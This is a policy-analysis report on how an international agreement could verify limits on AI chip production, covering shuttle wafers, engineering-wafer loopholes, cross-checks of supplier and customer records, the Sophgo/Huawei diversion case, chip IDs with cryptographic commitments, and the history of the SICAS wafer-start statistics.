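Some engineering wafers, called multi-project wafers, carry designs from several customers who share one mask set. Every layer of a chip needs its own mask, and a complete set for an advanced process is too expensive for a university or startup that wants a few prototypes. The industry calls such a run a shuttle because it starts on a fixed date with the designs of customers who have booked a place. TSMC's CyberShuttle program, which began in 1998, offers up to ten runs a month on processes from 0.5 micrometers to 2 nm.

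A single run can include many projects. The NW AI Hub (2026), an American group that helps universities, startups and a national laboratory make chips, put sixteen projects on a TSMC shuttle in January 2026. Tiny Tapeout, which serves hobbyists and students, divides the space further into small tiles. One run in 2025 had about 300 tiles available for public projects.

Customers can also buy places through Muse Semiconductor, which resells TSMC runs, or on IHP's open shuttle. Europractice sells places on many lines, including TSMC's, and publishes a separate calendar for those runs, *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026). The table below compares their terms with imec's price list for a gallium nitride run (2019).

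| Program | Dies for each customer | Published price or size |
|---|---|---|
| Europractice, TSMC runs | Under 200 in a standard order | Not in the calendar |
| Muse Semiconductor, 300 mm wafers | 100 | Designs as small as 1 mm² |
| IHP, open shuttle | 20 | €1,500 per mm², falling to €1,000 if demand is high |
| imec, gallium nitride | 100 | €30,000 for a die of about 27 mm² |
| Tiny Tapeout, on an IHP process | Each die shared by many designs | €50 per tile |

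The quantities are small because customers want prototypes and because one wafer holds many small chips. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Foundry Services* page, 25 wafers of 300 mm yield 250,000 chips of 7 square millimeters. At that rate, the average small-volume project the page describes, at 50,000 chips, would need five wafers.

Large AI dies fit badly on a shuttle because they take up space needed for other customers' designs. An H100 die nearly fills a single lithography exposure, leaving almost no room for others. A customer who orders 200 dies of 25 square millimeters each gets 5,000 square millimeters of silicon, about the area of six H100 dies.

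TSMC's whole shuttle program is also small. Assuming each of its ten shuttles a month used a full lot of 25 wafers, the program would need 250 wafers a month across all the company's fabs. Only some of those wafers would use an advanced process. Europractice's 2026 calendar lists six runs at 16 nm but only one date at 7 nm, with another to follow.

### What happens to the leftover dies?

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 full-size exposures. If each exposure prints every design once, a wafer carries 60 copies of each, and two wafers are enough to give every customer 100 dies. In practice the foundry may need more, because a straight saw cut that frees one design can go through its neighbors. If the foundry runs a full lot of 25 wafers, it prints 1,500 copies of each design and has 1,400 left after filling an order for 100.

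Some of the surplus goes to customers. According to its price list, imec may ship more chips than the customer ordered, and Europractice's customers can get more than 200 dies if they wait up to three weeks longer. At IHP, a customer can rent a whole wafer to take measurements, and that wafer presumably carries other customers' designs too. These practices are harmless, but they make the number of dies ordered a poor guide to the number that left the foundry. An agreement would have to require the foundry to record surplus dies, and to store them or have inspectors watch their destruction.

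A wafer count can't show whose chips a shuttle wafer carries, because the wafer is counted once whether it has one customer or 300. To identify the customers, inspectors would need a map of the mask set showing the position, size and customer of each design. They could check the map by measuring a finished wafer, without learning the details of the designs, because any undeclared design would have to occupy space that the map assigns to another customer or leaves blank.

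Much of this information already exists outside the foundry. Customers must register their designs with Europractice weeks before a run, and several of the chip makers it represents also require export-control forms. A government that controlled both the foundry and the customers could fake the registrations, but it would have to do so before the masks existed.

Published calendars would also help inspectors find shuttle wafers in a fab's records. For each TSMC run, Europractice lists the fab, the estimated shipping date and the tape-out date, when the finished designs are sent for mask-making. The 7 nm run was due to tape out on April 7, 2026 and ship on August 6, 121 days later. Tower Semiconductor's calendar (2026) also names the plant for each run. If a fab's records showed no shuttle lot between those dates, or ten lots for a run that needed one, inspectors would know to ask why.

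### Which rule would work best?

An agreement could label engineering wafers, exempt small numbers of them, cap their starts, or control what happens when they finish. The table below shows each rule applied on its own at the example fab, assuming that only product wafers count toward a limit on AI chips and that the operator relabels as many of them as the rule allows. Each finished wafer yields 30 good dies, and the figures do not account for scrap.

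| Rule | Good AI dies a year from relabeled wafers | Main cost to honest research |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose code for every lot | No fixed limit | Some paperwork |
| Exemption for up to 37 wafers a month | 13,000 | None below the threshold |
| Cap of 1,000 engineering starts a month | 360,000 | Delays when a process is new |
| Storage or destruction of all finished engineering wafers | None, if every wafer reaches the store | No chips to test or send to customers |

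A purpose code would be the easiest to introduce. FabTime's software already lets managers sort lots by owner, with labels such as manufacturing, engineering and development, though some fabs use the same label for all of them. The operator chooses the code, but inspectors could compare it with the plan for the experiment. At D2, an engineer had to file a start request and a table of planned splits, and a committee had to approve the experiment before any wafers started. A fab could send inspectors a digital fingerprint of each plan before the wafers start and show them the plan itself only if they questioned the lot. Companies would still resist, because the plans show what their engineers are trying to fix, which is some of their most sensitive information.

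The IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement lets a state ask for small amounts of nuclear material to be exempted from safeguards. Exempt plutonium and enriched uranium may not total more than one kilogram for the whole country, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment. One kilogram is an eighth of the significant quantity of plutonium. Safeguards apply again if the operator wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material.

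The threshold of 37 wafers in the table is an eighth of 300. It would suit a university laboratory, but it is too high for a strict agreement, since 13,000 dies could fill hundreds of clusters of 16. It would also have to apply to a whole country, as the nuclear limit does. If each of the 145 research and pilot lines in the OECD's data could start 37 unreported wafers a month, the total would exceed 5,000 a month, although most of these lines probably can't make advanced chips.

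The IAEA also has a simplified arrangement, the small quantities protocol, for countries with little or no nuclear material. The standard text from 1974 suspended most inspections and reports, which left the agency with little means of confirming that a country still qualified. The 2006 revision excludes any country that has or plans a nuclear facility, and it restores the right to inspect. A chip agreement could copy this approach by basing exemptions on a line's machines instead of its declared output. A line that can only make 130 nm radio chips could be exempt however many wafers it starts, as long as inspectors may visit to confirm that nobody has installed better machines. If any of its wafers went to an advanced fab for a few steps, that fab would have to enter them in its own account.

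D2 also shows how a cap can fail. Intel limited the number of development wafers in the fab at any time, but wafers on long-term hold didn't count toward the limit. Engineers could put some lots on hold, start new ones and bring the old ones back later. Rastogi called this exemption a loophole, although perhaps a necessary one. These engineers were only competing for machine time, and an operator trying to evade a treaty would have a stronger motive to use it. A cap would therefore have to include held wafers until they finished or reached the scrap store.

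In Manda and Uzsoy's model, nearly all experiments take place during a ramp-up, so a monthly cap would also do the most harm then. An allowance spread over two or three years would cause less delay. But even a well-designed cap only limits how many production wafers an operator can relabel as development wafers. Inspectors would still have to check whether the wafers under the cap were really for development.

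Controlling finished wafers deals with relabeling most directly, because a wafer of AI dies is equally useful whatever its code. But compulsory destruction would go too far, because engineers have to run new chips for long periods to see whether they fail, customers need samples, and a shuttle that shipped nothing would be pointless. Ziarnetzky and colleagues also note that some engineering lots yield samples that companies can sell.

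It would be better to store finished engineering wafers under seal and let the fab withdraw them when it needs to. Any AI dies it withdrew would count toward the production limit, like dies from a product wafer. To keep dies from counting, the fab would have to destroy them while inspectors watched. Combined with a purpose code, this would let engineers start as many wafers as they liked, and an operator would gain nothing by relabeling a finished product wafer as engineering. Unfinished wafers that left the line would remain a risk, so inspectors would have to count those in the engineering scrap store as carefully as product scrap.

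Shuttle customers could have a small separate allowance, measured by silicon area so that it wouldn't matter how they divided it into dies. If the limit were 5,000 square millimeters per customer in each run, it would take more than 16,000 orders to match the silicon in 100,000 H100s, and nobody could place that many unnoticed. Three orders would be enough to match 16 H100s, although a cluster of small chips would be slower and harder to build. An agreement with a limit as low as 16 H100s would therefore have to track prototype AI chips individually, even when a student designed them.

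## Which outside records could check the fab's books?

The fab writes its own ledger entries, whether a wafer is declared as product, test or engineering. If the operator leaves a wafer lot out of every ledger and hides it during counts, the books will still balance. But a foundry buys its blank wafers from other companies and sells nearly everything it finishes. Its suppliers and customers keep records too, and the operator would have to persuade them to change theirs to match.

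### Two records of one delivery

Nuclear plants record each delivery twice. The sender states how much material is in the batch, and the receiver measures it on arrival. The IAEA calls any gap between the two figures a shipper/receiver difference. If a drum leaves one plant with 100 kg of uranium oxide and the next plant measures 95 kg, the difference is an apparent loss of 5 kg. A code in the receiver's accounts shows whether the plant measured the batch itself or accepted another plant's figures. This matters because a receiver that copies the delivery note will never report a difference.

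The IAEA compares the two sides itself, which it calls transit matching. It pairs every reported shipment with a receipt and every receipt with a shipment, including those that cross borders. Twice a year it sends governments the results and asks about anything unresolved. It can also add up the differences over several periods, which would reveal small but consistent losses.

Wafers are easier to match than uranium because nobody has to measure them. The example fab receives 37,000 new blanks a month, or 1,480 boxes of 25. If the supplier's report listed 37,000 codes and the fab's sorters had scanned only 36,975, inspectors would know which 25 wafers to ask about, and those could be the blanks for a hidden lot. Matching by code also prevents false alarms when some boxes are still on a truck at the end of the month.

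### Who sells the blanks?

Five companies make most of the world's 300 mm wafers: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. Chinese producers such as Eswin are adding capacity. An agreement would therefore need reports from perhaps a dozen firms. Most of the information should already exist, because the supplier marks each wafer, packs it in a numbered box and sends an invoice, and customs officials keep their own record if the box crosses a border.

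Published totals for wafer shipments are far too coarse to check a single fab. Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026), citing SEMI, gives worldwide shipments of 3,756 million square inches for the third quarter. That is equivalent to roughly 34 million 300 mm wafers at about 110 square inches each. The example fab starts 90,000 product wafers a quarter, or 0.26% of the total. Hiding 1% of its starts would take 900 blank wafers a quarter, but SEMI rounds its total to the nearest million square inches, which is more than 9,000 wafers.

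Shipments also change quickly. SEMI (2026) reported 3,573 million square inches for the second quarter, 183 million more than in the first. That increase would be enough for the product starts of 18 fabs like the one in the example.

The cost of the blanks would not expose an evader either. SEMI reported that the industry sold 12,973 million square inches of silicon for $11.4 billion in 2025, an average of 88 cents per square inch, or about $96 for a 300 mm wafer. At that price, the 3,600 blanks for a year of hidden production would cost about $350,000, less than the revenue from selling 25 finished wafers at $15,000 each.

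### How tightly do deliveries limit starts?

Every product wafer starts as a blank, so the fab can't start more product wafers than the number of blanks it receives plus any it takes from stock. The table below shows the most product wafers the example fab could have started in a year, given what inspectors know. Each row assumes they know more than in the row above. The fab declared 360,000. The last column assumes the fab makes 2 nm chips, and so receives 81,000 reclaimed wafers a month and buys 20,000 new test wafers instead of 6,000.

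| What inspectors know | Example fab | Same fab at 2 nm |
|---|---|---|
| All deliveries, but not how much of a 40,000-wafer stock the fab used | 484,000 (34% above declared) | 1,624,000 (351%) |
| The stock at the start and end of the year, which is unchanged | 444,000 (23%) | 1,584,000 (340%) |
| Which deliveries were reclaimed wafers | 444,000 (23%) | 612,000 (70%) |
| How many blanks became engineering wafers | 432,000 (20%) | 600,000 (67%) |
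| How many became test wafers, to within 5% | 363,600 (1%) | 372,000 (3%) |

With supplier totals alone, inspectors could detect only a very large deception. The limit falls to 1% in the last row because inspectors have a good figure for test wafers, but that figure comes from the ledger that fabs have kept least carefully. At 2 nm, inspectors would have to know the number of new test wafers to within 1.5% to reach the same limit. The third row also assumes that no reclaimed wafer becomes a product wafer, which inspectors would have to confirm from the codes.

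Blank wafers are also used in bonding and advanced packaging, which Evertiq reports have supported demand for 300 mm polished wafers. A company with a packaging plant next to its fab could claim that any missing blanks went there, so the plant would need its own ledger for them.

Codes on individual wafers are much more useful than totals. If every supplier reports each wafer's code and buyer, inspectors can ask the fab where a particular wafer went. If they found one of the 882 hidden wafers on the example fab's line, its supplier could look up who had bought it. The operator could grind off the code and add another, but a copied code would appear twice, and an invented one would not be on any supplier's list.

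An evader would therefore look for blanks that no supplier had reported. One source is a stockpile from before the agreement. The 18,000 blanks needed for five years of hidden production would cost about $1.7 million and fit in 720 boxes. Their surfaces might deteriorate in storage, though the fab could probably clean them again. Suppliers could help reveal such a stockpile by handing over several years of old delivery records when the agreement began.

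A fab could also get undeclared wafers from a buyer outside the agreement, such as a maker of power chips that orders a few hundred extra wafers a month and resells them. To detect this, inspectors would need reports on all buyers of 300 mm wafers, and some of those buyers would need to keep at least a simple wafer account. The most difficult case is a government that controls both a wafer maker and a fab, because it could order both to omit the same boxes from their records, and the shipper/receiver difference would be zero.

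### Finished wafers at the other end

Packaging firms publish little about how they receive wafers, but their work requires a record of which lots and wafers have arrived. For each tested wafer, they also need a map of which dies passed, because their machines pick up only the good dies. The chip designer, who pays for the wafers, has a purchase order and an invoice. All these records should agree with the fab's shipping ledger.

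Customers have a strong reason to check for missing wafers, since a lot of 25 is worth $375,000 at $15,000 per wafer. If the operator diverted a lot and recorded it as shipped, the customer would soon complain. Customers' receipt records can expose wafers taken from the declared output, but they can't expose a hidden lot whose buyer is complicit, because no other customer ordered those wafers.

A further difficulty for AI chips is that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging they need, with no alternative of comparable scale or yield, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. When TSMC's fab sends wafers to TSMC's packaging plant, the same company writes both records. Comparing them would still catch theft or clerical errors, but not records that the company falsified on its government's orders.

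Memory makers' shipment records could provide a more independent check. Inspectors could compare them with the number of processors the packaging plant reported. The 108,000 good dies from a year of hidden production would make 54,000 processors with two dies each. If each processor used eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the plant would need 432,000 stacks for them, and a gap that large would be hard to explain as breakage.

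Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that some companies, instead of relying on paperwork, used to have employees watch a production run at the fab, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. The article calls this expensive, open to abuse, and unwieldy when a product combines dies from several sources. Inspectors could still use the method for an occasional test, following a few randomly chosen lots all the way to the customer.

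### The chips that Sophgo ordered

In the fall of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). This is the best-known recent case of AI chips being diverted from a foundry, and it did not involve a hidden wafer. American export rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, and TSMC said it had delivered nothing to Huawei since September 2020, as heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports.

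Attention turned to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain. TechSpot, citing a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, says Huawei was suspected of passing its designs through Sophgo to TSMC for manufacture. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which responded that it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, Verdict reports. That April, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case.

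Estimates of how much Huawei obtained differ widely. Patel and colleagues, writing within weeks of the discovery, estimated that it had obtained thousands of advanced wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* cites a later Reuters figure of nearly 3 million chips. At 60 dies per wafer, 3 million dies would take 50,000 wafers. Smaller dies would take fewer wafers, but almost certainly still tens of thousands. If the later figure is right, the diversion was more than ten times as large as hiding 1% of the example fab's starts for a year.

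A wafer account would have balanced throughout. TSMC presumably recorded the starts, finished the wafers and invoiced Sophgo for them, and Sophgo's records of receipt would have matched. The problem was who received the chips afterward. Under a cap on total AI chip production, the chips would have counted whoever bought them, provided that TSMC had classified them correctly. If the agreement had instead restricted who could own the chips, the wafer account would not have shown a breach.

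Still, a breakdown of wafers by customer and die size might have raised questions earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, a foundry can't tell from a design who originally developed it or who will use it. But the article argues that this order should have caused alarm because a little-known company had submitted a chip with tens of billions of transistors, which is very expensive to develop. Inspectors who saw tens of thousands of wafers going to such a customer could have asked for its sales records.

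The US government has since put more of the burden on foundries. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, describes a new rule that bars fabs from relying on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a chip is. This should make it harder to disguise an AI processor as something weaker, but it doesn't prevent a customer from describing a chip accurately and then selling it to someone else.

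When TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, the chips it had already delivered remained in circulation. About a year later, in October 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of a newer Huawei processor, the 910C. Huawei may have been using up a stockpile.

### A number in every die

TechInsights could tell which company had made the die. Investigators could have used a number stored in the die to trace it to its wafer, and from there to the order. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the industry-standard version of this number, the electronic chip ID (ECID), which typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. A tester writes the ECID during wafer test, before the die is packaged, by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon.

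An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Changing it is much harder. An attacker can blow more fuses, which would corrupt the number, but can't restore a blown one. To write a number of their choice, the attacker would have to expose the silicon, rebuild its circuits with a focused ion beam, and repackage the die well enough to fool a laboratory.

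Inspectors could use these numbers to test old entries in the wafer account. Lot K731.0, for example, started with 25 wafers and finished with 23 because the fab scrapped wafers 4 and 22. If an inspector in a data center read a chip's number and found that it came from wafer 22, somebody must have saved the scratched wafer and packaged its working dies. The inspector would then know that the scrap entry was false, or at least incomplete, even if the fab had long since destroyed the other evidence.

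If 1% of the chips in a group of data centers came from undeclared wafers, inspectors would have to read the serial numbers of about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding one. But an evader would probably keep undeclared chips in a secret data center. The operator could also give them the same serial numbers as declared chips. Inspectors would then discover a copy only if they read both chips or found the declared one somewhere else.

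Cankaya infers that TSMC keeps a list of these numbers, but doesn't have confirmation from the company. The inference is reasonable because a foundry needs to trace defects. Some customers send their wafers to another company for testing, though, and then the numbers may be in that company's records.

### Committing to the list

A list of chip numbers is little use if someone can alter it after a dispute begins. Cankaya worries about insiders and cites a 2025 case in which Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's 2 nm secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images. An employee with similar access to a database could delete the records of smuggled chips. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the list that makes later changes detectable without revealing the contents.

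The method uses a hash function, the same kind of program that would fingerprint the fab's hourly carrier lists. A hash function turns any data into a string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different sets of data that produce the same hash. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. The table shows how this works for the records of four chips, A, B, C and D, where h is the hash function.

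| Step | What the program calculates |
|---|---|
| Hash each record | h(A), h(B), h(C), h(D) |
| Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair | P = h(h(A), h(B)) and Q = h(h(C), h(D)) |
| Join the two results and hash them | R = h(P, Q) |

TSMC would publish only R, the root. If an employee later changed the record of chip C, h(C) would change, and so would Q and R. Anyone who recalculated the root would see that it no longer matched the published one.

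The tree also lets TSMC prove that one chip is on the list without revealing the other chips' records. To prove this for chip C, TSMC gives the inspector C's record, h(D) and P. The inspector hashes the record, combines the result with h(D) to get Q, and combines P with Q to get R. If R matches the published root, C was on the list when TSMC made the commitment. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof. The example fab finishes about 20.7 million dies a year, including defective ones, so a proof for one of them would need 25 hashes.

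Chip numbers follow a pattern, so someone who saw h(D) could guess likely numbers and hash them until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it would prevent this.

Under Cankaya's proposal, TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without revealing the batch's size. The individual records would stay private, though inspectors with clearance could see them if necessary. Web browsers already rely on the same technique to check a public log of the certificates that identify websites. Cankaya argues that it would cost almost nothing and that TSMC should start soon, because people will trust a root more if it dates from before a dispute.

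### What if the list was false from the start?

A commitment can't show that the list was complete when the company made it. If the operator of the example fab left out 108,000 hidden dies, the program would still calculate a valid root from the rest.

Cankaya answers this objection in a footnote, calling the scenario somewhat contrived. Somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments really wanted them, and pressure TSMC into cooperating without outsiders or potential whistleblowers noticing. This reply is fair for chips made before an agreement exists, since few people had a reason to hide them from a treaty, but it is much weaker for chips made afterward. A government that intends to cheat can then have the operator omit each hidden lot as it finishes, so every root will already be false when it is published.

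Even an incomplete list would put the operator at some risk. If inspectors later found a chip whose number wasn't on it, the operator couldn't add the number to the old batch and claim it had always been there. To prevent late additions to new batches, an agreement could require the fab to commit to each wafer's dies before the wafer left the site.

Inspectors could use the wafer account to test whether the list is complete, at least for declared wafers. The example fab finishes 28,800 product wafers a month, so at 60 dies per wafer the list should grow by 1,728,000 entries a month. To check this, inspectors would need to know the size of each batch, even if the public didn't. The list should include every die and its test result. Otherwise, an operator could report good dies as failures and sell them secretly. If inspectors found a working chip that the committed list recorded as a failure,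 the operator would have to explain it.

Cankaya also cites a 2019 method by Zhang and Guin that would extend the record beyond the fab. Each company that handled a chip would add a digital signature to the chip's number when passing it on. This would work like the nuclear comparison of shipments and receipts, but for individual chips. In a case like Sophgo's, investigators who read the number of a chip found in a Huawei processor could see which company had last signed for it.

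### Who would compare the records?

Wafer suppliers, foundries and chip designers won't want to show one another their records. A supplier's delivery list shows how fast each customer is growing, and a foundry's shows how many chips each designer has ordered. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral third-party verification authorities and ways to share data confidentially. Their main concern is tampering, but such an authority could also compare deliveries with receipts. They would apply the strictest checks to the most critical chips. For wafer accounting, that would mean requiring full wafer codes from advanced fabs and perhaps only totals from fabs that make older chips.

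The industry has some interest in outside checks for its own reasons. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarizes a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD on how to prove that a chip is genuine. He argued that every major step from wafer fabrication to distribution should leave a permanent record, and that third parties should audit the records so that customers don't have to take a manufacturer's word. Such an audit would start from chips that somebody is selling, so it wouldn't look for wafers missing from the records.

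Cryptography might reduce how much data the authority needs to see. Hasler (2022) describes a project to let companies in the chip production chain perform calculations on one another's data while keeping each company's data private. At present, they mostly rely on confidentiality contracts or a trusted third party. A supplier and a fab could each enter a list of wafer codes and learn only which codes appeared on one list but not the other. If both reported honestly, the only codes returned would be for wafers still in transit. But the calculation wouldn't reveal a box of wafers that both companies left out, so inspectors would still have to visit the supplier's plant and compare the wafers it makes with the wafers it reports.

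## What happened when chip makers were asked to report wafer starts?

From 1994 to 2011, many of the world's chip makers voluntarily reported their wafer starts through a program called Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS). Each quarter they gave their figures to an outside firm, which added them up so that competitors saw only the totals. The program ended after the fourth quarter of 2011 because some of the most important companies had left. No program since has counted actual starts across the industry in the same way, so SICAS is the closest precedent for the declarations that a treaty would need.

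### How the program worked

Five trade associations, from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, supported SICAS. SICAS (2009), a Japanese-language release of one quarter's results, describes how the program was organized. It had 27 member companies at the time, and they chose representatives to run it. Its secretariat was in the Netherlands. Any chip maker could join, even if it belonged to none of the associations.

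Four times a year, each member sent its capacity and its actual wafer starts, divided by region, to an outside data collector. A central collector then combined the regional figures into world totals. The collectors showed only these totals to anyone else, including the members.

The members all reported their figures in thousands of wafers a week, averaged over the quarter, and calculated capacity as if their fabs ran 24 hours a day, every day of the year. They included all their own fabs but left out wafers that other chip makers processed for them, since those companies might report them too. For most chips, the program converted the figures to 8-inch equivalents. It also sorted them into broad categories by how fine the process was. In 2009 the finest category covered everything below 80 nm, so it combined the 65 nm and 45 nm generations.

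These rules protected secrets well, but the release describes no check on whether a member's figures were true. The published methods of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the industry's sales statistics program, don't describe one either. According to WSTS's *Information Management*, its collectors work to the standards of certified public accountants, and WSTS itself never receives any single company's revenue. Collectors could meet those standards when adding up the figures and still include false ones. The central collector also adds estimates for companies that don't take part.

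### One quarter and its corrections

The table below shows figures for the third quarter of 2007, as the trade magazine Solid State Technology (2007) reported them. MOS is the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips. The last row adds simple components such as single power transistors.

| Category | Capacity (thousand wafers a week) | Actual starts (thousand wafers a week) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
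| All integrated circuits | 2,102.1 | 1,882.6 | 89.6% |
| MOS circuits | 2,025.4 | 1,818.9 | 89.8% |
| MOS circuits finer than 120 nm | 934.8 | 867.5 | 92.8% |
| All semiconductors | 2,288.1 | 2,044.9 | 89.4% |

The magazine's text puts an "M" after these numbers, but its tables are in thousands. The fabs that reported worldwide therefore had capacity for about 2.10 million integrated-circuit wafers a week and started about 1.88 million.

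The example fab's 30,000 monthly starts equal about 15,600 of these 8-inch wafers a week, or 0.8% of the world total. If its operator had hidden 1% of its starts, the total would have fallen by about 156 wafers a week. SICAS rounded to the nearest hundred, so the published figure might have dropped by 100 or 200.

The program's own corrections were far larger. By the time Solid State Technology's *SICAS* (2008) printed the next quarter's results, the program had revised third-quarter utilization from 89.6% to 89.9%, mainly because reported capacity was lower. It made a larger change to the first quarter of 2007, lowering its count of actual starts by 1.5%, from 1,654,700 a week to 1,629,900. Over 13 weeks, the difference is about 322,000 8-inch wafers, or 143,000 wafers of 300 mm, which the example fab would need nearly five months to start.

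The magazine gave no reason for the change. Perhaps one company had found a mistake, or had moved some products to another category. An outsider who saw only the totals couldn't tell which company had revised its figures, let alone which fab.

Still, SICAS measured how much capacity was in use, which capacity figures alone can't show. During the financial crisis, integrated-circuit capacity fell by 3.7% between the first and second quarters of 2009, while utilization rose from 56.8% to 77.8%. Multiplying capacity by utilization gives about 1.13 million starts a week in the first quarter and 1.49 million in the second, an increase of almost a third.

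### A pool of one

The Taiwanese foundries TSMC and UMC and the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya left SICAS in 2011, and were missing from its membership list from the second quarter on. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warned that this made comparisons with earlier quarters invalid in most categories. It suggested adding the capacity figures that TSMC and UMC gave their investors. This was a sensible fix, but it depended on both companies continuing to publish those figures.

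The program ended with its report for the fourth quarter. EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) quotes the closing notice, which attributed the decision to "significant changes in the SICAS program participation base in 2011". Despite that headline, SICAS's own executive committee made the decision, not the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade group that distributed the reports. SIA president Brian Toohey explained this in *SIA committed to data programs, says chief*, and said the SIA needed to find a way to fill the gap.

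TSMC told EE Times that it considered detailed capacity information, such as a breakdown by process generation, a trade secret. UMC then left the survey because it would have been the only Taiwanese contract foundry in it, and its spokesman said the results would have reflected "a data pool of one".

Pooling hides a company's figure only if the pool includes enough other companies and they are large enough. If a published category contains two foundries that together started 280,000 wafers in a week, the one that started 60,000 can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival started 220,000. With ten foundries, the subtraction gives only a combined figure for the other nine. But if one of the ten has 90% of the category, anyone can estimate its wafer starts to within about a tenth from the published total.

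The sales statistics had the same weakness. AMD and Intel together had almost the whole market for microprocessors, so each could work out the other's sales from the WSTS figures. AMD left WSTS in late 2011 and Intel followed early in 2012. Both said only that taking part was no longer worthwhile, but most observers assumed they left because the figures revealed their sales to each other. WSTS had dealt with a similar problem in 2004, when Xilinx and Altera held more than 90% of the market for programmable logic chips, by merging that category with another type of logic chip. Bill McClean, president of the research firm IC Insights, suggested merging categories again to bring Intel back.

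The sales program survived these departures. WSC (2026), a June 2026 joint statement by the World Semiconductor Council, still used WSTS data to put the world's 2025 chip sales at $795.6 billion. Broader categories are good enough for tracking whether the market is growing, but they would make a count of AI chips useless. TSMC has so few rivals in the most advanced logic that a narrow category would reveal its figures. Merging AI processors with phone processors would hide those figures, but it would also hide the number that the agreement was meant to limit.

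McClean also estimated that SICAS covered 88% of the world's capacity when the SIA first published the report in the 1990s, 70% just before the Taiwanese companies left, and 57% at the end. More of the coverage was therefore lost before those departures than because of them. Companies that never joined had probably built many of the new fabs. A voluntary count can lose coverage this way every year, even if no member leaves.

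By the end, it was also hard to know whether the count showed the right trend. SICAS showed utilization falling from 90.6% to 86.2% in the last quarter of 2011, but a survey by another trade group, the GSA, found that it rose that quarter, according to Solid State Technology's *Semiconductor wafer fab utilization rates bucked expectations in late 2011*. The two surveys had different participants, which may fully explain the disagreement.

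### Databases of fabs

Analysts who want figures for a single fab now buy them. SEMI's *Historical World Fab Report* covers more than 1,800 production lines, with details such as their owners, wafer sizes, products and capacity. SEMI compiles it from industry sources, public filings and other material. TechInsights sells a database of 300 mm fabs. DRI, a reseller, offers another that covers more than 400 fabs and includes forecasts of wafer starts and utilization.

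These products improve on SICAS by identifying individual fabs. Their drawback compared with SICAS is that companies can't opt out of being listed but don't have to provide accurate data, so analysts fill the gaps with estimates.

The OECD shows how far such estimates can differ. It compared the processes that Samsung's foundry business advertised on its website with those that SEMI and TechInsights listed as in production. Only 3 nm and 28 nm appeared in all three sources. SEMI's list had no 4, 5 or 7 nm process, though AI chips have used all of these generations. For GlobalFoundries, SEMI left out three processes that the company said it offered and included two that it didn't mention.

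SEMI gives each fab one process generation, often the finest it can make, while TechInsights may list four for the same fab, with a rough share of capacity for each. A fab that makes a few wafers at 40 nm and many at 130 nm can therefore be listed as a 40 nm fab in SEMI's data, and the OECD warns that this tends to exaggerate advanced capacity. Neither firm divides capacity among special versions of a process, such as those for radio or power chips.

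The OECD built its own production database from three commercial releases, dated summer 2023, September 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, then checked and corrected the data using company filings, interviews and news reports. It considered confidence intervals meaningless because the figures were informed guesses, not measurements with a known error. Its contracts with the data sellers prevent it from publishing data that would reveal a single company's figures, so it publishes only totals for whole economies.

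China is the hardest case. The OECD notes that some companies have little reason to disclose their capacity while other governments are complaining about excess production. It also notes that databases have sometimes added investments in Chinese fabs only after journalists reported them. A government that meant to evade a treaty would have a much stronger reason to withhold this information.

Inspectors could still use these databases to list fabs to ask about. If a line appeared in SEMI's data but not in a government's declaration, the government would have to explain the difference. The databases would help little in judging how many wafers a declared fab had started, because starts fluctuate more than capacity. SEMI (2024) forecast that world capacity would reach 33.7 million 8-inch equivalents a month in 2025. Electronics Media reports that in one recent period, annual growth in starts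 ranged from −4.7% in 2019 to 19.0% in 2021, while capacity growth stayed between 4.0% and 8.5%.

### What companies tell investors

Foundries also publish some wafer figures themselves. UMC's quarterly reports have listed capacity for each fab, and TSMC's have given total wafer shipments. A TSMC spokeswoman said in 2012 that the company would keep giving investors general information about utilization even though it had left SICAS.

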